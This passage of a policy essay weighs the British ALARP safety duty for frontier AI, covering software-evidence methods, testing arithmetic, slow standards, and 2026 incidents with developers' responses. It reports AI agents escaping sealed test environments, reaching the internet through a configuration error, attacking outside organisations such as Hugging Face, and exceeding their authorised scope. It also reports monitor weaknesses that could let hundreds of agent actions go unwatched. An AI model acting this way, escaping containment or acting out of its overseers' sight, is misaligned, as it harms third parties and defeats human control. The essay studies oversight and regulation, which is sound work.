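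The best counterargument is the safety record of airliners. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods of aircraft software developers as quite elementary, mostly reviews of the code and tests, but slow and expensive. Yet those developers have avoided the kind of mistake that such methods are meant to catch. Their record suggests that a rigorous process can produce very reliable software even if nobody can calculate how reliable it is, though it does not show which practices matter. Aircraft manufacturers also change their designs in small steps, and trained pilots fly them, so another industry that copied only the software process could not expect the same record.

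### Confidence as reasonably practicable

British defence policy moved away from prescribed processes. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that the 2007 version of Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to make a safety case with varied evidence. That left contractors unsure how much evidence was enough.

Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that evidence can be judged only by how well it supports a specific safety claim. A million tests showing that a braking program responds within a tenth of a second are not evidence that it brakes for the right objects.

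The York engineers also applied the logic of ALARP to evidence, under the name ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". The developer lists the gaps in its knowledge about the software and closes each one unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the confidence gained. For example, a developer that has never checked how its braking software behaves in heavy rain must do so unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the doubt the check would remove.

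This has a clear advantage for software, because a gap in the evidence is often easier to see than a fault. It also discourages developers from treating their ignorance of faults as evidence of safety. But confidence has no natural monetary value, and Menon and colleagues found no agreement on how to include it in an ALARP argument.

The value of evidence can be estimated from the faults it would reveal. Suppose an independent review of the braking software costs £300,000, and one review in 20 finds a fault that would otherwise cause £1 million of harm. The review prevents £50,000 of harm on average, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the limit is £500,000 and the developer must commission it. If only one review in 50 found such a fault, the limit would be £200,000 and the developer could refuse. Applying ACARP this way therefore requires an estimate of how often reviews find faults, instead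 of how often the software fails. This is some improvement, because a company can count the faults its reviews find.

### Machine learning with a bounded task

Engineers can check conventional software line by line against its specification, but they cannot do this for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has developed methods for assuring such systems, summarised in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). One, AMLAS, covers the machine-learning component, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Another, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system, including its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for.

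Their example is a satellite whose neural network looks for wildfires in its images and alerts the emergency services. The engineers begin with the hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm, and turn them into numerical requirements. The system must:

- locate a fire to within 200 metres;
- report it within three hours of its start;
- detect 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures;
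- raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

They then derive requirements for the network and the data that trains it, and collect evidence that it meets them.

Testing is adequate here. By the 3/*n* rule, about 60 varied fires without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system misses no more than 5 per cent of fires. The engineers can test this way because they know what counts as a failure and because their target is far less demanding than one failure in a billion.

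The satellite's engineers stop when they meet the requirements. The full ALARP test would also require them to consider whether they could cheaply detect 97 per cent. The York methods allow for that question, since Habli and colleagues want developers to justify the trade-off between benefits and remaining risk to the people affected. But the requirement on false alarms is based on the existing service, not on a comparison of costs.

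### Military systems and self-driving cars

The Ministry of Defence has kept ALARP. Since the loss of Nimrod XV230, named senior officers have had to satisfy themselves that the risk to life from the equipment under their command is ALARP and tolerable. JSP 936, the ministry's AI directive published in November 2024, adds rules for AI to the existing safety regulations. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer who answers for its responsible use of AI.

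ALARP suits military equipment partly because commanders have to protect more than safety. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Sophisticated technology protects a crew from the enemy, but protecting them from the system's own faults calls for a simple, conservative design. An air defence system that waits for a person to confirm each target is less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft and more likely to let a missile through. A commander can weigh these risks against each other under ALARP, but a fixed failure rate would not help with that choice.

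Parliament chose a different standard for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had concluded that deciding how safe is safe enough was a political choice for ministers. A comparison with human drivers suits a political choice because the public understands it and there are good statistics on human driving. ALARP offers no such comparison, so if a robotaxi killed somebody, a minister would have to defend it by explaining that a further safeguard would have cost too much.

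A robotaxi fleet can pass the comparison with careful human drivers and fail ALARP, or the reverse. Suppose careful drivers would kill ten people a year on the fleet's journeys, and the fleet kills five. It passes the comparison, but if a software change costing £1 million a year would save one more life a year, ALARP requires the change, because these calculations value a life at £2 million. If the fleet instead killed 12 people a year and no affordable precaution remained, it would fail the comparison, but ALARP might allow it to continue. Ministers could combine the two tests by including in the principles a duty to keep improving safety.

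Matching human drivers may also not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that the public would tolerate from self-driving vehicles only a hundredth of the risk it accepts from human drivers. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that before release would take 100 times as many miles as showing equality, so some of the evidence has to come from use. By late 2025 the American robotaxi company Waymo had reported more than 100 million driverless miles and, by its own analysis, far fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have caused. That is persuasive evidence on injuries but still too little to settle the question of deaths.

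### What carries over to frontier models

The arithmetic of testing applies directly to frontier models. A developer can run test conversations much faster than people hold them, which avoids the delay that makes aircraft testing impractical, but the models are also used on an enormous scale. Suppose a model gets through 100,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer. The 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is then about one in 33,000. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day, this rate would allow up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. That bound could be good enough for a model with a known, modest task, but it would be useless where a dangerous answer could help someone build a biological weapon.

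The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not show how reliable it will be in another, and a general-purpose model is used in more environments than anyone can sample. Attackers add to the problem because they look for inputs that make the model fail. If the model failed on one request in 33,000, an attacker who generated 100,000 similar requests by computer would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, even without learning from unsuccessful attempts.

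Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The first five cover the system's surroundings, what it should do, its hazards, the resulting safety requirements, and a check that those requirements address every hazard. The sixth and seventh are the detailed specification and the proof that the finished system meets it, and the eighth is the safety case. The sixth and seventh are difficult for any machine-learning system. For a general-purpose model, the first five also cannot be completed, because its uses are open-ended. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave those five steps to the companies that build applications.

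They think the current substitutes for the seventh step, such as random tests and hired attackers, give very low confidence. They add that a developer cannot get from everyday reliability to the level a critical system needs by trying harder at the same methods. They also criticise retraining a model to correct its own behaviour, comparing it to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument offers a structure for dividing the work. An ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk is at the top, followed by arguments about each system that uses AI, and then arguments about the models inside those systems. Habli and colleagues object that much frontier safety research treats a dangerous capability as if it were a harm. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen cannot hurt anyone until a person with a motive, materials and access uses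 the explanation. Separating the model from its surroundings shows where else somebody could add a precaution, for example at the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

This works well for a hospital that adopts a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes. The hospital can list the hazards, set requirements and test against them, much as the satellite's engineers did. But when anyone can use the model for anything, the case for safety depends mostly on the argument about the model itself. Habli and colleagues support that argument with tests, audits and attempts to break the safeguards, the same evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby find so weak.

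It is also hard to judge a model by comparing it with a human, because no careful and competent human answers 100 million questions a day from strangers. Developers can estimate the harm a model adds by comparing what an attacker achieves with and without it, but this does not establish how much added harm the public should accept.

Precautions outside the model transfer best to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that operators can keep a reactor safe by watching a few external measurements, such as temperature and pressure, without following every event in the core. A developer could similarly limit an agent's network traffic, spending and access to files without understanding how the model reasons. These limits work like the mechanical trip in the chemical plant, and many are cheap, like the data cap in the example of stolen weights. They do less for a model that only gives advice, because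 checking whether an answer about biology is dangerous can be nearly as hard as writing it.

Some precautions remove the need to estimate a probability. A civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not hold enough fissile material, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, an agent on a computer with no physical connection to any other cannot attack another company over the internet, however capable it is. That argument no longer holds once the developer connects the computer, and customers will pay for little of what a disconnected agent can do.

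Bloomfield and Rushby also want the amount of evidence to depend on how quickly a developer would notice a bad decision and whether it could recover. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a safeguard after release, so it can reasonably start with limited access and learn from use. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither, so before release it would need to resolve the doubts that remain after testing.

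## Whether good practice and outside checks can keep pace with AI

A flexible duty relies on somebody to establish good practice and on somebody outside the company to tell the company when it has done too little. No British regulator does either job for frontier AI, so defenders of ALARP have to show that something else can do both and change as fast as the models do.

### How fast practice goes out of date

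The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in hacking by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* looks at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends, and AISI cannot yet say whether a faster trend has begun.

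The table below compares those two rates with how long rules and practices take to arrive. The embedded evaluators in the first row are outside researchers who work inside a developer.

| What takes the time | How long | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months | Growth, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI signs up embedded evaluators after promising to | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
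| The EU postpones its first high-risk duties | 16 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| Illinois's audits begin in 2028, counting from February 2026 | 23 months | 7 times | 30 times |
| A standards body writes a typical international standard | 3 years | 23 times | 200 times |
| Officials made a British factory regulation before the 1974 Act | 5 years | 180 times | 7,000 times |

AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, and the bottom rows go far beyond what it could measure. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview already completes all six tasks of eight hours or more every time. The ability to complete longer tasks also does not translate directly into more harm, since AISI's simulated company networks are small and undefended. Still, by the time a standard written around today's models came out, the newest models would probably be much more capable than the ones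 it described.

The EU has already struggled to produce AI standards on time. In May 2023 the European Commission asked European standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was a main reason the EU postponed the duties for these systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

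Defenders of ALARP see the slow pace of standards as another argument for a flexible duty. Some precautions also go out of date slowly, such as the data cap in the stolen-weights example.

Other precautions soon become outdated, including some that security staff take for granted. While OpenAI was testing its defences in the autumn, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much common web software. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), somebody had fixed the cause in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but the maintainers had not released a new version. A company that installed every update on the day it appeared would still have had the flaw. Companies that rely on updates assume that attackers seldom find such flaws before the maintainers do, and capable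 agents make that assumption less safe.

### What a developer could copy

International standards for managing AI risk exist, but Ziosi and colleagues note that they were written mostly with narrow systems in mind. Developers' own safety policies cover similar dangers, but some treat a capability threshold as a point at which to stop and others as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The policies often leave out the safety margin that European guidance calls for, which allows for weak tests and for improvements after the assessment.

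AI firms also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Some use human performance, some their own previous model and some a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk grows without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the best one on sale, the risk could reach 2.6 times the original after ten releases, even though every release passed. HSE would not accept such a comparison as good practice just because every firm used it.

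Courts may fill part of the gap. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note, says that voluntary promises six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, the first such suit by a state. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and poor oversight.

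California has to prove these allegations. It is relying on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, because California law has no general duty like the one in section 3 of the 1974 Act. In Britain, the company would have the burden of proof.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, as Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Under the reasoning in *Baker*, that reply could hurt the company as much as help it, because a hazard is harder to call unforeseeable if every laboratory has met it. A judgment would probably take years, but it might define a reasonable test environment for the whole industry, much as *Edwards* settled what a mine owner must work out before an accident.

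### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, but they also weakened their commitments to stop. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote its policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

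OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company held back frontier training and moved staff and computers to safety work. One part of the training stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned run waited until 28 August. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October.

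Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

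In each case the company itself made the decision. An ALARP duty would have affected them differently:

| Decision | Evidence behind it | Effect of an ALARP duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Its position against competitors | Silent on the pledge, but the duty to reduce risk would remain |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | Would probably require a pause in the affected work |
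| Anthropic pauses evaluations and training environments (August) | Apparently, the escapes it had disclosed in July | Would require it for the faulty tests, and perhaps for the rest |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A new escape | Would probably require it |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its own tests of the model | Would allow it, and might require it |

The risk behind the September pause is easier to assess than most AI risks because there is a record of escapes. If we count only those in early July and on 20 September, OpenAI's agents got out about once every five weeks. At that rate, the chance of an escape in any 11 days of training is about one in four. Suppose the pause cost £150 million in idle computers and delay, and the disproportion factor is 10. ALARP would then have required OpenAI to pause if an average escape would do more than about £60 million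 of harm. The damage at Hugging Face was probably less than that, but an attack on a bank or a hospital network could easily cost more.

The calculation understates the case for pausing. Two escapes is too low a count, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Repairs made during the pause also protect all later training. An inspector might have asked the harder question of why the August pause had not already led OpenAI to cut off internet access wherever training could do without it.

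Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. The sacrifice is the extra income the newer model would have earned, so ALARP could more readily require a company to withhold an upgrade than to withhold its only product. The company would also have to consider a limited release and what its own staff might do with the model while customers waited.

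Anthropic's change of policy is the hardest of these decisions to judge. A serious argument for it is that a careful developer that pauses while less careful rivals continue may lose influence and leave the world no safer. Under ALARP, a developer could still argue this, but only for a particular model and safeguard, and with figures. A rival's progress would not excuse a risk in HSE's unacceptable band. Only Parliament could remove the duty, so a developer could not withdraw from it as it can from its own promise.

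OpenAI also decided when to restart. On 23 October, three weeks after the event, it announced that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. ONR, by contrast, can require a nuclear operator to get its consent before restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown.

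### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company monitors and responds to its models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

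Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public.

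SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, will run tests through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against embedding anyone in a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

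OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within that run, and plans to test the company's monitors.
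- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

Several safety researchers complained that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), nobody on the programme can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat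 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept its September promise.

The terms matter particularly for ALARP because an inspector needs to know why the company has not done more. Nearly everything in the OpenAI agreements concerns how models behave and whether monitors catch misbehaviour, which helps with the risk side of the comparison. The published plans do not assign anyone to examine the safeguards that OpenAI considered and rejected, or what they would have cost.

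If an engineer told Apollo's team that her group had proposed cutting off internet access in June and that managers refused because it would cause delay, that would be strong evidence that a reasonable precaution was left out. Apollo could publish her account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, and the evaluators cannot see the messages that would prove it. Apollo does have the right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the missing information was.

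Embedded evaluators can still be more independent than QinetiQ, which supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. Anthropic has since given METR more access, which suggests that it wanted more than approval.

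There are few such organisations, and METR is working inside both companies while also investigating incidents. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a lack of money is probably less of a constraint than a lack of experienced staff. An evaluator that holds a laboratory's secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

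### Who could order a developer to do more

Evaluators can embarrass a developer, but they cannot make it stop, and the White House accord adds little power. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review compliance. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Four months from signature to standards is very fast, but the standards are internal.

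State laws are firmer but slower. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress want compulsory security audits nationwide.

An audit can be a weak substitute for an ALARP inspection if it only compares a company's conduct with the company's published policy. If Anthropic had gone ahead without adequate safeguards in January 2026, an auditor would have had to record a broken promise. By March the policy had changed, and an auditor checking the same conduct might have found nothing wrong. An inspector applying ALARP would have asked in both months whether the company could reasonably have done more.

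The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order safeguards. It can restrict a model or take it off the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The accompanying code of practice expects developers to explain in writing why they are going ahead with a release, as Ziosi and colleagues note. If the Commission also asked them to list the precautions they had rejected, it would be close to running an ALARP regime, though without the gross disproportion test.

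It does not seem to have ordered any model off the market so far. Its powers also centre on models that developers place on the market, but an internal research model did most of the damage in July. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies use their newest systems internally first, where outsiders see least.

### Two readings of the same year

Defenders can say that a good deal of practice developed in a few months, without a statute. Anthropic had METR's staff at work about five weeks after promising to admit evaluators. OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in September. Both companies accepted that outsiders may publish criticism. Older industries often changed this much only after a disaster that killed many people.

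Critics can point out that the companies choose the evaluators, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Developers have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. Three OpenAI safety employees lost their jobs in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio quotes him calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back".

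Apollo's reports on OpenAI should follow its four-month pilot in 2027. It would help the defenders' case if OpenAI disputed a damaging finding, let Apollo publish it anyway and then made significant sacrifices to act on it. It would also help if a court or regulator held another developer to the same practice. Repeated refusals to confirm what employees had said would support the critics, as would an evaluator losing its access after a hostile report.

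The length of a pause is also informative. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and Anthropic's lasted several weeks. Neither company has yet held back an important model for months while a rival sold a better one, and Anthropic's new policy no longer commits it to wait in that situation.
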